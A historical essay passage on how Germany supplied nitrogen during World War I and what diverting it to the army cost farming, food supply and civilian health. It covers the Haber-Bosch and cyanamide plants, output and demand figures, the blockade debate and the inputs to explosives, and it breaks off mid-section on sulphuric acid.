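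The next day the organic chemist Emil Fischer presented a report on nitrogen he had prepared for the War Raw Materials Department. He recommended using the Haber-Bosch process on a large scale and converting the ammonia into nitric acid by a method still far from technically perfect. He and Haber warned of a coming crisis in the acid supply.

BASF had competitors for the work. The owners of the Gerthe plant told Fischer they could build 20 plants that would together make 6,000 tonnes of sodium nitrate a month from coke-oven ammonia. This contained less than 1,000 t N, under a quarter of the monthly 4,300 t N that the planners settled on in the autumn. The plants would also have needed platinum.

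In October Bosch made what Germans later called the *Salpeterversprechen*, or saltpetre promise. According to Travis, he guaranteed that an enlarged plant at Oppau would meet the needs of BASF's military contract from about March or April 1915. In November the War Ministry promised BASF millions of marks in subsidies, along with other help. Haber, acting for the government, also negotiated a large increase in ammonia production, which the two sides settled in January 1915 with a state subsidy of six million marks. The word "saltpetre" may have been literal, since BASF at first had to turn its weak acid into sodium nitrate before anyone could make explosives with it.

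Some later accounts describe a larger promise. BASF's *Who we are* mentions only supplying the military leadership with saltpetre for munitions, but according to the German patent office (DPMA), Bosch promised that his company would completely replace imported saltpetre. Borchers, in *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*, writes that Bosch assured the army command that it would always have enough ammunition.

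BASF could not have kept a promise to replace all the imports. Travis quotes a 1919 newspaper estimate that Germany used 750,000 tonnes of Chile saltpetre in 1913, containing 116,000 t N, and most of it went to farms. In 1915 the Haber-Bosch process produced 12,200 t N. A narrower promise, tied to a particular contract and a date in the spring, is much easier to believe. That was still bold, because in October 1914 BASF had a good catalyst but had never made nitric acid from ammonia on an industrial scale.

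### The race in 1915

Parts of the Oppau acid plant started up on 9 February 1915, while builders were still working on the rest. This was less than five months after the War Ministry's order and slightly before Bosch's date. Travis says BASF produced concentrated acid from May. Both dates can be right if the plant made only weak acid, or sodium nitrate, in its first months.

Bosch was at first unwilling to share BASF's process for making nitric acid, but soon after production started at Oppau, BASF gave it to Bayer, Agfa, the Austrian war administration and a wood-distilling company in Konstanz, which built their own oxidation plants. In December 1915 nitric acid production reached the target of 4,300 t N a month. Germany's last stocks of Chile saltpetre were almost gone by then, and Fehr concludes in the Deutsches Museum collection that the new acid came just in time for the war to continue.

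Those stocks must have been much larger than the Antwerp haul. If acid production rose steadily from nothing at the start of February to 4,300 t N in December, it would have supplied about 24,000 t N over the year, leaving some 31,000 t N of the army's needs to come from elsewhere. If nearly all of that was saltpetre, Germany used about 200,000 tonnes of it in 1915, ten times what it had captured at Antwerp. This figure is rough, because Norwegian nitrate covered a little of the gap and the army may have received less than it needed. But 200,000 tonnes is only about three months of pre-war imports, and warehouses, factories and fertiliser dealers could well have held that much together when the department began seizing it. Haber's figure of 14,000 tonnes probably covered only part of the total, since that amount would have lasted three weeks at November's rate.

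Commercial stocks, which nobody had laid in for a war, therefore gave Germany most of the time it needed. BASF's early start also helped, because its chemists had spent roughly nine months looking for a catalyst before the fighting began. If they had started in August 1914 and taken as long, the saltpetre would have run out well before the new plants could replace it. The government might then have narrowed the gap by finding more platinum or having the army fire fewer shells.

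The target was already becoming too low when the plants reached it. At 4,300 t N a month, they could make 51,600 t N a year, slightly less than the army had needed in 1915. Fehr puts the army's needs for 1916 at 70,000 t N.

The new plants only converted ammonia into nitric acid, so they added no fixed nitrogen to the supply and lost some in the process. At the 90% yield in BASF's patent, making 4,300 t N of acid a month would have taken almost 4,800 t N of ammonia. By January 1916 Oppau had raised its output to 80 tonnes of ammonia a day, or about 2,000 t N a month. More than half of the ammonia for the acid therefore had to come from coking plants, gasworks and cyanamide works, whose nitrogen had mostly gone to farmers before the war.

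## Synthetic ammonia and its rivals, and whether the war depended on it

Germany had to fix more nitrogen to supply the army without taking it from the farms. The country could burn air in an electric arc, make cyanamide, recover more ammonia from coal, or build more Haber-Bosch plants. In the winter of 1914–15 the government planned to rely mainly on cyanamide. By 1918 about half of Germany's fixed nitrogen came from the Haber-Bosch process. Many people later believed that Germany would have had to stop fighting in 1915 without this process.

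### Four sources of fixed nitrogen

The electric arc was the simplest method chemically. The Norwegian physicist Kristian Birkeland and the engineer Samuel Eyde used a magnet to spread an arc into a disc of flame two metres across. According to Travis, the air left the flame containing 2 to 3% nitric oxide, which the works then turned into nitric acid much as other works did with the gas from burnt ammonia. At that concentration, an arc works had to heat a large volume of air to fix a small amount of nitrogen.

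Child's *Recent Progress in Nitrogen Fixation* compared the electricity each process used in the mid-1920s. The arc process took 68,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per tonne of nitrogen. At that rate, fixing the 55,000 tonnes of nitrogen that the German army needed in 1915 would have taken about 570,000 horsepower, day and night. Two Norwegian plants running on cheap water power used about 380,000 horsepower between them. Besides the two small German arc works at Rhina and Zschornewitz, Travis mentions one at Muldenstein, near Bitterfeld, which closed early in 1917, mainly for lack of brown coal.

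The chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro came across the cyanamide process in the 1890s, while looking for a new way to make the cyanide that mines used to extract gold. The manufacturer first heats lime and coke in an electric furnace to make calcium carbide, then grinds the carbide to a powder and heats it in pure nitrogen:

CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C

This reaction gives off heat and only needs starting, so most of the electricity goes into making the carbide. The product, calcium cyanamide, came out of the oven as a grey-black clinker, about a fifth of it nitrogen. Farmers could spread it on their fields once the factory had ground it up. To get ammonia, the factory had to treat it with steam:

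CaCN₂ + 3H₂O → CaCO₃ + 2NH₃

Child gives 15,000 kWh per tonne of nitrogen for the cyanamide process, less than a quarter of the figure for the arc process. Fehr's chapter in Vaupel puts cyanamide's energy use at about half that of the arc process, perhaps because he also counts the coal that goes into the carbide.

At BASF, which made its hydrogen from coke and steam, the Haber-Bosch process used only 4,000 kWh of electricity, not counting the energy in the coke. A plant that made its hydrogen by splitting water with electricity used 20,000 kWh, more than a cyanamide works. BASF's process therefore saved so much electricity only because Germany had coke for the hydrogen.

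Coking plants and gasworks used hardly any extra energy to recover ammonia, since they were heating the coal anyway. But the yield was low. *Industrial Chemical Monographs*, an early textbook series, puts it at 4 to 5 pounds per ton of coal. To gain another 10,000 tonnes of nitrogen, Germany would have had to coke about five million more tonnes of coal and find a use for the coke.

Making cyanamide also took a lot of labour. Until the works had mechanical hammers, men broke the lime and coke to size with sledgehammers, then broke up the blocks of carbide and cyanamide by hand. A Haber-Bosch plant handled mostly gases and needed fewer workers for the same output, though its equipment was far more complicated. Even so, BASF's works at Leuna had 11,000 labourers and 2,500 craftsmen in 1923, when it made 220,000 t of fixed nitrogen.

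The cheapest source of nitrogen depended on what the buyer wanted. BASF's fertiliser still cost more than cyanamide in 1914, but makers of nitric acid needed ammonia. The Haber-Bosch process made ammonia directly, while a cyanamide works had to make carbide, turn it into cyanamide and then treat the cyanamide with steam.

### Why the state first chose cyanamide

The War Ministry had ordered the new acid plants, but the Prussian Ministry of Agriculture was the first to take up the problem of fixing more nitrogen. Fehr reports that by October 1914 its officials expected the Haber-Bosch process to be cheaper in the long run. They still favoured cyanamide because they thought they could get new cyanamide works built much more quickly and cheaply.

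They had good reasons. Companies had opened five cyanamide factories in Germany between 1905 and 1913, while BASF had only one Haber-Bosch factory, which still broke down often. The cyanamide works at Trostberg in Bavaria could already turn cyanamide into ammonia and then into nitric acid. The ministry mainly wanted fertiliser, which the works could supply without making ammonia.

Personal and financial ties also favoured cyanamide. Karl Helfferich, who became head of the Reich Treasury around the turn of the year, had sat on the board of Deutsche Bank, a large investor in the industry. Rathenau wanted new cyanamide works too, and fell out with Haber and Emil Fischer, who preferred BASF. The company had made enemies before the war by publicly calling cyanamide little more than dark muck.

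In December 1914 BASF and the cyanamide works at Knapsack, near Cologne, agreed to expand with the help of state loans. The Bayerische Stickstoffwerke, Frank and Caro's company, held out for a promise that the state would buy its cyanamide. In March 1915 the Treasury commissioned the company to build and run two state-owned works, at Piesteritz on the Elbe and at Königshütte in Upper Silesia, despite bitter opposition from BASF. The government now planned to raise cyanamide production from 10,000 to 86,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, and Haber-Bosch production from 7,000 to 56,000 tonnes.

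Helfferich also proposed a state monopoly of the nitrogen trade to protect sales of cyanamide. BASF and other opponents campaigned against it with propaganda, and the plan failed in the Reichstag. Many farmers disliked cyanamide, a new fertiliser that was difficult to spread, and no suitable spreading machine was available until the end of 1915.

Travis thinks the orders for cyanamide works were hardly bad decisions, even allowing for the interests of the people who made them. Piesteritz and Königshütte were both producing by the end of 1915, less than ten months after the Treasury's order.

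The United States later faced a similar choice, and its experience supports his view. According to Child, it built a plant in Alabama with a modified Haber process for about $13 million, but had so little confidence in it that it also built a cyanamide plant nearby, at Muscle Shoals, for $70 million. The cyanamide plant had about five times the capacity, so the two cost roughly the same per tonne of capacity. The Haber plant never worked satisfactorily. The cyanamide plant was begun in December 1917, too late to contribute to the war, but it passed a thorough test in 1919. For anyone without BASF's experience, cyanamide was the safer choice.

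### Leuna and the Hindenburg Programme

The army's growing demand for nitric acid changed the government's mind. In the spring of 1916 the War Ministry wanted another large increase in nitrogen production, this time mainly as ammonia, and it chose the Haber-Bosch process. Bosch had been lobbying for a second factory since the end of 1915.

The new site was at Leuna, near Merseburg in central Germany. French aircraft had first bombed Oppau on 27 May 1915, and Leuna was much farther from the front. It also had water, brown coal and gypsum nearby. KuLaDig's *Industriestandort Leuna mit Altstandort Ammoniakwerk Merseburg/Leuna-Werke*, an entry in a German heritage database, describes the aim of the contract as independence from imported Chile saltpetre.

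Helfferich wanted the Reich to own the factory, as it did at Piesteritz, but BASF refused. Under an agreement of 10 April 1916, the company accepted the cost of construction, while the Reich provided subsidies and promised to buy the entire output until peace came. This removed much of the commercial risk, and BASF would still own a huge ammonia works after the war.

How much the state paid BASF in all is unclear. The subsidy of January 1915 was only six million marks, but American visitors in June 1919 heard that the government had advanced more than 200 million marks towards the plant at Ludwigshafen and Oppau. If "advanced" meant lent, BASF may have repaid little of the real value because, as Fehr notes, postwar inflation allowed the nitrogen companies to shed their debts to the state.

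Construction began on 19 May 1916. In August, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over the army command and drew up the Hindenburg Programme, a plan to raise arms output steeply. It called for twice as much powder, which meant roughly twice as much nitrogen for the army. Germany was already increasing its ammunition output. Travis puts the 1916 total at 36 million shells, four times as many as in 1915.

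The planners originally wanted Leuna to make 30,000 t N a year. A contract of December 1916 raised this to 130,000 t N, and in 1918 the target became 200,000 t N. Travis's lecture gives planned capacities of 36,000, 160,000 and 240,000 tons. These are almost exactly the same amounts if he is counting tons of ammonia rather than nitrogen.

The government was still considering expanding cyanamide production in September 1916. In a letter of 20 September, Hindenburg's office demanded that the Reich Chancellor take nitrogen from agriculture for powder. The letter put monthly ammonia production at 8,000 tons from coke ovens, 5,000 from the Haber-Bosch plant at Oppau and 4,700 from cyanamide works, so Haber-Bosch supplied only 28% of the total. Officials who met in Berlin the same day agreed that no single process could meet the need. They discussed building a new cyanamide works near Trostberg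 and tripling production at Königshütte.

But the Hindenburg Programme used so much coal, transport and labour that all three ran short. Ludendorff concluded that cyanamide had no future because it needed too much coal and too many workers. In April 1917 the army's powder and explosives commission also judged the Haber-Bosch process clearly superior. Meanwhile, the army's procurement office for weapons and ammunition, which put guns first, had taken over responsibility for nitrogen from the War Raw Materials Department. The state provided no new money for expanding cyanamide production, and the existing works could not get enough coal to run at full capacity.

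Leuna also suffered from the coal shortage and the bitter winter of 1916–17. Its first train of ammonia left for Ludwigshafen on 28 April 1917, with "Death to the French" chalked on the leading wagon. The factory had taken just over eleven months to build, only slightly longer than the cyanamide plant at Piesteritz, so cyanamide had lost most of its advantage in speed. Nobody could have counted on this in 1914, but BASF had since learned a great deal from running and enlarging Oppau, which had ten converters by September 1916, each twelve metres tall.

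### What the factories produced

Fehr gives the following output in tonnes of nitrogen. The last column is the total minus cyanamide and Haber-Bosch, and almost all of it was by-product ammonia from coking plants and gasworks.

| Year | Total output | Haber-Bosch | Cyanamide | Remainder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1913 | 118,900 | – | – | – |
| 1914 | 114,880 | – | – | – |
| 1915 | 96,180 | 12,200 | 14,700 | 69,280 |
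| 1916 | 153,220 | 51,000 | 34,000 | 68,220 |
| 1917 | 168,370 | 75,000 | 36,600 | 56,770 |
| 1918 | 183,650 | 94,000 | 35,600 | 54,050 |

Germany produced less fixed nitrogen in 1915 than before the war, despite the new plants. By-product ammonia must have supplied more than 100,000 t N in 1913, since the other two processes could then make only about 17,000 t N a year. By-product output had fallen by about a third by 1915 and by almost half by 1918. Total output did not rise well above the pre-war level until 1916, and even in 1918 it did not reach the 225,000 t N that Germany had used each year in peacetime.

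Many accounts overstate Haber-Bosch output by quoting the factories' capacity at the end of the war. A British mission that inspected German chemical works in February 1919 estimated production in 1918 at 650 tons of ammonia a day, 250 at Oppau and 400 at Leuna. At that rate, a full year's output would be about 195,000 t N, more than twice the actual Haber-Bosch output for 1918. The difference is probably partly because Leuna was still growing, so the plants made much more per day at the end of the year than at the beginning. Shortages and breakdowns would also have kept them below full capacity.

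The cyanamide figures also confuse capacity with output. At the end of the war the German works could make almost 600,000 tons of cyanamide a year, containing about 120,000 t of nitrogen, but they made less than a third of that. Travis described the 600,000 tons as output in his lecture, but as capacity, "if not actual output", in his book.

Child describes Oppau as a plant for 110,000 tons of ammonia a year, finished in 1913, but it was then making about a tenth of that. If it had been as large as Child thought, Germany would have entered the war with a single factory able to fix 90,000 t N a year, more than the army needed in either 1915 or 1916. The British mission found no sign that the German government had arranged beforehand to use the dye companies' factories for the war, though Lord Moulton, who ran Britain's explosives supply, claimed that Germany had waited for its "Haber factories"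 to be ready before going to war.

### Could Germany have fought on without Haber-Bosch?

The claim that synthetic ammonia saved Germany has several versions. In 1923 Herbert Levinstein, a British chemist and industrialist, wrote that Germany would have collapsed after the Marne without the ammonia plant at Oppau. Victor Lefebure, a chemist who had worked on gas warfare for the British army, thought Germany could not have kept fighting after the summer of 1915. According to the chemist Otto Hahn's later recollection, the physicist Max Planck said at a 1935 memorial meeting for Haber that Germany would have collapsed within three months. 1914-1918-Online repeats the view that without synthetic nitrogen, a munitions shortage would have cost Germany the war by 1915, but synthetic nitrogen includes cyanamide as well as ammonia.

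Levinstein and Planck cannot be right, because Oppau made fertiliser until late 1914 and turned no ammonia into nitric acid before February 1915. It can therefore have contributed almost nothing to the shells the army fired in the first six months of the war. The next table tests the claim for 1915 and later by subtracting Haber-Bosch output from the total and comparing the rest with Fehr's estimates of military demand, again in t N.

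| Year | Output without Haber-Bosch | Military demand | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1915 | 83,980 | 55,000 | +28,980 |
| 1916 | 102,220 | 70,000 | +32,220 |
| 1917 | 93,370 | 95,000 | −1,630 |
| 1918 | 89,650 | 110,000 | −20,350 |

On these figures, Germany could have supplied the army with nitrogen in 1915 and 1916 without the Haber-Bosch process, if it was willing to take nitrogen from the farms. In 1915 the army could not have done without a way to turn ammonia into nitric acid. From about 1917 Haber-Bosch was indispensable too, because the army needed more nitrogen than the other sources produced. By 1918 the army would have been short of almost a fifth of its needs without it, even if farmers had received none.

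The result for 1915 is fairly safe. It leaves out the remaining stocks of Chile saltpetre, which covered much of the army's demand that year, and the nitrogen lost in making acid. If Fehr's estimates count only the nitrogen in the finished acid, and the plants lost a tenth of the ammonia, the army would have needed about 61,000 t N of ammonia in 1915 and 78,000 t N in 1916, still less than the other sources produced. The shortage in 1917 would grow from under 2,000 to about 12,000 t N.

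Removing cyanamide as well tests the broader claim about synthetic nitrogen. In 1915 the remaining 69,280 t N would still have covered the army's needs, though only narrowly once losses are included. In 1916 it would have fallen slightly short, and in 1918 it would have covered less than half. Germany therefore needed to fix nitrogen from the air about a year before it needed the Haber-Bosch process specifically.

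But the calculation holds everything else fixed, and the government would surely have reacted to losing its best process. The most obvious remedy was to make more cyanamide. In 1918 the existing works had spare capacity to fix another 84,000 t N, if they could get the coal and workers. France, helped by its water power, had raised its cyanamide output from 7,500 tons in 1913 to 100,000 in 1917.

On a rough estimate from Child's figures, the electricity that went into 94,000 t N of Haber-Bosch ammonia in 1918 could have made about 25,000 t N of cyanamide, slightly more than the gap in the table. The coke that BASF used for hydrogen would also have been available. But the cyanamide works would have needed more labour, and steam to turn their product into ammonia, and they probably used more power in wartime than in the 1920s. The army might just have met its needs for 1918 this way, but almost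 nothing would have been left for the farms.

The army could also have planned for less. Its demand in 1917 and 1918 followed from the Hindenburg Programme, which assumed that more nitrogen would become available. If the army had kept its use at the 1916 level of 70,000 t N, the other sources would have covered its needs in every year. Germany would then have had far fewer shells than it did, while its enemies were increasing their supply. It might have held out for a while, but it probably could not have fought on the same scale.

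The answer also depends on why Germany lacks the process. If the ammonia converters at Oppau had failed in 1915, BASF would still have had its brown oxide catalyst for making nitric acid. If Haber and Bosch had never developed the synthesis, BASF might not have found that catalyst in time, because the search for it drew on the ammonia experiments. Germany would then have needed much more platinum, and 1915 could have been far more dangerous than one would conclude from the nitrogen figures.

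According to Travis, the claim that the Haber-Bosch process sustained the munitions industry throughout the war, or at least from 1915, is unsubstantiated. He notes that cyanamide and coke-oven ammonia were still important in September 1916, and he dates the rise of Haber-Bosch to the opening of Leuna in 1917. Fehr's figures support him on the early years. Some who made the claim also had a reason to stress the power of German chemistry. For example, the American edition of Lefebure's book was published for the Chemical Foundation, which was lobbying for a strong American dye industry.

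The chemist Harold Hartley, a member of the British mission of 1919, claimed more cautiously that without Haber-Bosch Germany probably could not have continued the war after 1916. That is close to the date in the calculation, but Hartley was also considering Germany's need for fertiliser. In 1916 the army's demand left about 83,000 t N for everyone else. Without Haber-Bosch it would have left only 32,000 t N, so the process was already important to the food supply a year before the army depended on it.

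## What the diversion of nitrogen cost farming and the food supply

Germany supplied its army with nitrogen largely by diverting it from farms. Fehr's chapter in Vaupel quotes fertiliser allocations that the agricultural economist Friedrich Aereboe published in 1927. In the fertiliser year 1914/15, German farmers received 98,000 tonnes of nitrogen, or 47% of what they needed. In 1915/16 they received 73,000 tonnes, or 35%.

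Both figures imply that the farms needed about 208,500 t N a year. In 1918 the factories produced 183,650 t N and the army needed 110,000 t N, which left about 73,650 t N, again about 35% of that need. Almost the same amount was left in 1917. Farmers probably received less, because mines and other industries also used nitrogen.

The rapid growth of Haber-Bosch production therefore did little for farmers. Its output rose by 43,000 tonnes of nitrogen between 1916 and 1918, but the army's demand rose by 40,000 tonnes, and coking plants and gasworks recovered about 14,000 tonnes less.

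Kramer's more optimistic figures for nitrogen production probably describe planned capacity. Kramer writes that by the end of 1915 German industry was producing 90% of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70% of what agriculture needed. But 70% of agriculture's needs would have been about 146,000 t N, one and a half times Germany's entire output that year. Kramer also puts BASF's output at 200,000 tons a year, far more than it actually made.

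### From fertiliser to harvest

With less fertiliser, each hectare yielded less. *Food Supply and World War One* (St John, 2023) summarises a 1989 book by the historian Avner Offer that is still central to the debate over German hunger. By Offer's figures, the rye harvest fell from 10.4 million tonnes in 1914 to 6.7 million in 1918, and the potato harvest fell from 45.6 million to 24.7 million.

Farmers also planted less. According to Kramer, the area under rye shrank by 23% over the war and the area under potatoes by 31.3%. If these figures cover the same territory and years as the harvests, a hectare of rye yielded about 16% less in 1918 than in 1914, and a hectare of potatoes about 21% less. The smaller planted area would then account for about three-fifths of the fall in each harvest, and lower yields for the rest.

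The smaller area was due mainly to a shortage of workers and horses, and had little to do with fertiliser. Farming lost 60% of its workers during the war, and the army requisitioned the horses that pulled the ploughs. Women, children, old men and prisoners of war could not do all the work of the missing men.

The shortage of nitrogen was only one reason for the lower yields. Supplies of phosphate fertiliser fell by half, and a crop that lacks phosphate cannot make full use of the nitrogen it gets. Farm animals also produced less manure because they were fewer and thinner, partly due to the loss of imported fodder.

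This fodder had also brought nitrogen into the country. Germany imported 6 million tonnes of it each year, containing about 120,000 t N at an assumed nitrogen content of 2%, which is low for a mixture of grain, bran and oilcake. That was roughly as much nitrogen as its Chile saltpetre contained. Much of it escaped into the air from dung heaps or left the farm in meat and milk, but the rest reached the fields as manure. The farms therefore lost a second supply of nitrogen, which does not appear in the fertiliser statistics.

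German farms were short of about 135,000 t of nitrogen in 1915/16. In field trials, a kilogram of nitrogen typically adds 15 to 20 kilograms of grain, so the shortage could have reduced the harvest by roughly 2 to 2.7 million tonnes. Howard's *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany* cites a July 1917 report, sent to London from Petrograd, that put the German grain harvest at 12 million tonnes, down from 21 million before the war. On these figures, the lack of fertiliser explains between a fifth and a third of the lost grain. Its real share was probably smaller, because farmers would have used some of the nitrogen on potatoes and sugar beet.

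Weather and disease affected harvests more than nitrogen supply did from one year to the next. In 1916 a wet season and blight ruined much of the potato crop, and farmers were short of the copper sprays that control blight. The potato harvest of 1917 was fairly good, although the army had left farms no more nitrogen than the year before.

### Rations and the turnip winter

The government made some of the shortages worse. Early in 1915 it ordered the slaughter of nine million pigs, a third of the herd, because pigs eat more calories and protein than their meat provides. It also set maximum prices for food, which led farmers to keep their produce off the normal markets and sell it privately for more. Rationing of bread, fat and sugar began in 1915, and a War Food Office took over managing supplies in May 1916.

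When potatoes ran short that winter, people in the towns ate swedes, a watery root that Germans normally fed to animals. They called it the turnip winter. The War Food Office aimed to provide 1,985 calories a day, but the ration was 1,336, and by July 1917 it had fallen to 1,100.

Few people lived on the ration alone. By Offer's estimate, most could add about half as much again from the black market, which would have raised a ration of 1,336 calories to about 2,000 and one of 1,100 to 1,650. About a third of all food and half of all meat changed hands illegally. Black-market prices were often several times the pre-war level, so the poor could buy less. Women spent much of their time queuing or looking for food.

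The diet also became much more monotonous. According to Howard's figures, rations in the second half of 1918 supplied 94% of the potatoes people had eaten before the war and 82% of the sugar, but only 48% of the bread, 12% of the meat and 7% of the fats.

People who produced their own food did much better. Howard gives their average meat consumption as 60 grams a day in 1914 and 90 grams in 1918. Over the same years it fell from 285 to 127 grams in the army, and from 145 to 28 grams among civilians who depended on rations. Kramer cites German research that blames the turnip winter on farmers in surplus regions, who hoarded their potatoes or fed them to livestock. Farmers must have had food to hoard so much, but the bad harvest made their hoarding more harmful.

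### How many civilians died

Estimates of the deaths range widely. In December 1918 the German Health Office attributed 763,000 civilian deaths to the blockade by comparing wartime deaths with the peacetime level. This did not include influenza, which killed another 150,000 people according to 1914-1918-online's *German losses in World War One*. The Office published its figure before full returns for 1918 were available, while Germany was preparing to argue over reparations. In 1944 Bernhard Menne called the figure part of a "hateful legend".

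In 1928 the Office's former president, Franz Bumm, published a lower estimate of 424,000 deaths, including those from the shortage of heating. Offer gives the same figure, or 633,000 when influenza deaths are included.

Howard made a separate count by subtracting the number of civilian deaths in 1913 from the number in each later year:

| Year | Civilian deaths above the 1913 level |
|---|---:|
| 1914 | 42,369 |
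| 1915 | 8,871 |
| 1916 | 11,751 |
| 1917 | 68,598 |
| 1918 | 271,047 |
| 1919 | 71,449 |
| Total | 474,085 |

Howard thinks this confirms Bumm's 424,000. But Howard's total, unlike Bumm's, includes deaths from every cause, so it should be compared with the 633,000.

Influenza probably accounts for much of the jump in deaths in 1918. Howard, following Bumm, attributes only 3.9% of that year's extra deaths to it, or about 10,000, but other estimates range from 150,000 to 209,000. The larger figures fit the timing better. An average of about 79,000 civilians died each month in 1913, compared with 191,000 in October 1918 and 185,000 in November. Those two months, when the epidemic was at its worst, account for four-fifths of the year's extra deaths. Almost three times as many women aged 15 to 25 died in 1918 as in 1913, and this influenza was unusually deadly to young adults. Hunger may have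 made influenza harder to survive, but the food supply did not collapse so suddenly that autumn.

Howard's method also misses deaths because the civilian population was shrinking. Howard acknowledges that some 11 million men left it for the army, and births fell from 1.84 million in 1913 to 0.93 million in 1918. About 15% of babies died in their first year in 1913 and 15.8% in 1918, so infant deaths fell by roughly 130,000 a year because there were fewer infants. In the total, that drop cancels out an equal number of extra deaths at other ages. The true excess for the war was therefore probably well above Howard's total, and the Health Office's figure is less far-fetched than its critics thought.

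Women's death rates avoid much of this difficulty, because the army did not conscript women and a rate accounts for population size. Between 1913 and 1918 the rate rose from 14 to 22 per thousand in Germany, and from 12 to 15 in England, which also had influenza but had enough food. If the German rate had risen only as much as the English one, about 170,000 fewer women and girls would have died in 1918. Most of the extra deaths during the war came from diseases such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, which are more often fatal when people are badly fed and cold.

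All these methods count people who died because living conditions had worsened. They cannot separate the effects of the blockade from those of overwork, coal shortages and German food policy, and the Health Office was wrong to blame the blockade for every death.

### What the children's measurements show

Measurements of children's growth are better evidence of hunger, because nobody collected them to make a case about the blockade. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, used 590,088 measurements that school doctors and teachers across Germany made between 1914 and 1924, though the data for 1915 are missing. She compared the children after adjusting for age, sex, social class and place.

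In 1918 the children were on average 1.8 centimetres shorter than those of 1914. Average weight was lowest in 1919, at 0.57 kilograms below the 1914 level. Hunger first slows a child's weight gain and, if it lasts, slows growth in height, so the difference in height suggests a long shortage. Working-class children had been the shortest before the war, and they suffered most.

This is hard to reconcile with Offer's view that the food supply was, on average, enough to keep people healthy. He notes that women's average weight rose slightly from the middle of 1917. But farm families were eating more meat than before the war and city families hardly any, so an average may not show how badly city families fared. Babies had some protection because rationing gave extra milk to infants and pregnant women, and fewer births left more for each child. This may be why infant mortality rose so little while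 schoolchildren stopped growing normally.

Working-class children had regained their pre-war weight by 1921, and by 1923 they were taller than working-class children had been in 1914. Cox gives much of the credit to foreign food aid for poor children. She blames the blockade for the earlier hunger. The timing of the recovery fits that explanation, since the Allies partly relaxed the blockade in March 1919 and lifted it in July. But the end of the war also returned workers and horses to the farms and freed the nitrogen that the army had been using. The measurements prove that many children went hungry, but not how much of that hunger the blockade caused.

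### The blockade and German policy

Offer argues that Germany "was not starved to defeat", but that food shortages wore down the war effort until the country could no longer sustain it. Howard disagrees with him mainly about how severe the hunger was. Offer relied partly on reports by British officers who toured Germany after the armistice. Howard thinks these reports understated the hunger, and quotes one of the officers, who later wrote of children with swollen heads in a hospital in Frankfurt an der Oder. Howard deliberately does not address whether the blockade or four years of total war caused the shortages before the armistice.

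Kramer thinks problems within Germany, such as the loss of farm labour, probably reduced the food supply more than economic warfare did. He points to Russia, which had been a major exporter of food before the war yet had severe shortages in its cities by 1916. In *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, the economic historians Broadberry and Vonyó (2025) attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the blockade. They blame most of the fall on a collapse in home production, caused by the army taking too many men and other resources.

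They compare Germany with Britain, which fed its people adequately even though it had produced only 35% of its food before the war, while Germany had produced 80%. The British government guaranteed farmers minimum prices, had them plough up pasture for grain and potatoes, and eventually bought and sold 85% of the nation's food. By their figures, British consumption never fell below 3,300 calories a day for an average man.

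The comparison shows that price controls and rationing could work much better than they did in Germany, but it is not quite fair. Britain could still import food from North America, and its farmers ploughed up old grassland that had built up years of fertility. Germany had protected its grain farmers with tariffs and already had much of its land under crops, which needed fertiliser to keep up their yields.

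Nitrogen also makes it difficult to divide the blame into percentages. Part of the fall in home production, which looks like a German failure, came from the loss of Chile saltpetre and imported fodder. But Germany chose to give the army so much of the remaining nitrogen. If Germany had built the same factories and still been able to import the 116,000 t N it bought from Chile in 1913, its farms could have had about 190,000 t N in 1918, or 91% of what they needed. If the blockade had remained but the army had needed no nitrogen, they could have had 88%. Either change would have removed most of the fertiliser shortage, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a share of it.

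Historians also disagree about whether hunger ended the war. In October 1918 Ludendorff asked the Social Democratic leader Philipp Scheidemann whether he could raise public morale, and Scheidemann answered that it was "a question of potatoes". Offer thinks morale broke at home and in the navy before the army was finally beaten. Kramer replies that the food supply was better in 1918 than in the turnip winter, and that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision to stop fighting. Both may be partly right. The generals may have been responding to their defeats in France, while the sailors who mutinied had complained about their food since 1917.

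### Whether Germany replaced its nitrate

German chemists did replace Chile saltpetre for the army, but this left farms short of nitrogen. Fehr concludes that Germany could not solve its nitrogen problem during the war.

In 1918 the farms and the army together needed about 318,500 t N, and the factories made 58% of it. Germany could have met 57% of its needs in 1913, so demand had grown about as fast as supply over four years of building. Fehr adds that the new industry was large enough to cover civilian demand once the army stopped using nitrogen, so the farms could get the full benefit only in peacetime.

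## Sulphuric acid, cotton and glycerine for explosives

Nitrogen was only one of the things that went into a shell. Economists call inputs complementary when each is of little use without the others. The ingredients of an explosive are complementary in fixed proportions, because its chemical formula sets them. To make a tonne of TNT, for example, a factory needs at least 0.41 tonnes of toluene and 0.83 tonnes of nitric acid. With T tonnes of toluene and A tonnes of acid, the most it can make is

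TNT = the smaller of T / 0.41 and A / 0.83

A factory with 410 tonnes of toluene and 415 tonnes of acid can make 500 tonnes of TNT. Doubling the acid doubles the output, but any further increase requires more toluene as well. So once Germany had replaced Chile saltpetre, the scarcest of the other ingredients limited its output of explosives.

### The ingredients of a shell

A shell needs two explosives. The propellant burns behind it and drives it up the barrel, and the high explosive inside bursts it at the target. The propellant was smokeless powder, which consists mainly of nitrocellulose, such as guncotton. The maker dissolves the nitrocellulose in ether and alcohol and shapes it into grains. For double-base powder, according to *Manufacture of smokeless powder*, the solvent is mainly acetone, and the maker blends in nitroglycerine.

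The usual high explosive was TNT, which was made from toluene, a product of coal. Germany had coal, but demand for toluene rose so steeply that Vaupel lists it among the wartime shortages. Coking plants recovered both toluene and ammonia, and their ammonia output fell during the war, so they probably had less toluene to sell too.

Germany had made acetone from calcium acetate, a product of heating wood that it imported from the United States. Several German firms had been looking for a synthetic route since 1909, and from 1916–17 they made acetone on a large scale from acetylene, which was produced from coal and lime. The synthetic acetone was chemically identical, so powder makers didn't have to change anything, but making it took a great deal of energy.

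All these explosives also required sulphuric acid. When nitric acid reacts with cellulose, glycerine or toluene, it forms water, which dilutes the acid and slows the reaction. Sulphuric acid takes up the water. A factory can concentrate the used acid and reuse it, but it loses some each time.

### Sulphur from German mines

Manufacturers made most of their sulphuric acid from pyrites, a mineral of iron and sulphur. They roasted it in air to produce sulphur dioxide:

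4FeS₂ + 11O₂ → 2Fe₂O₃ + 8SO₂

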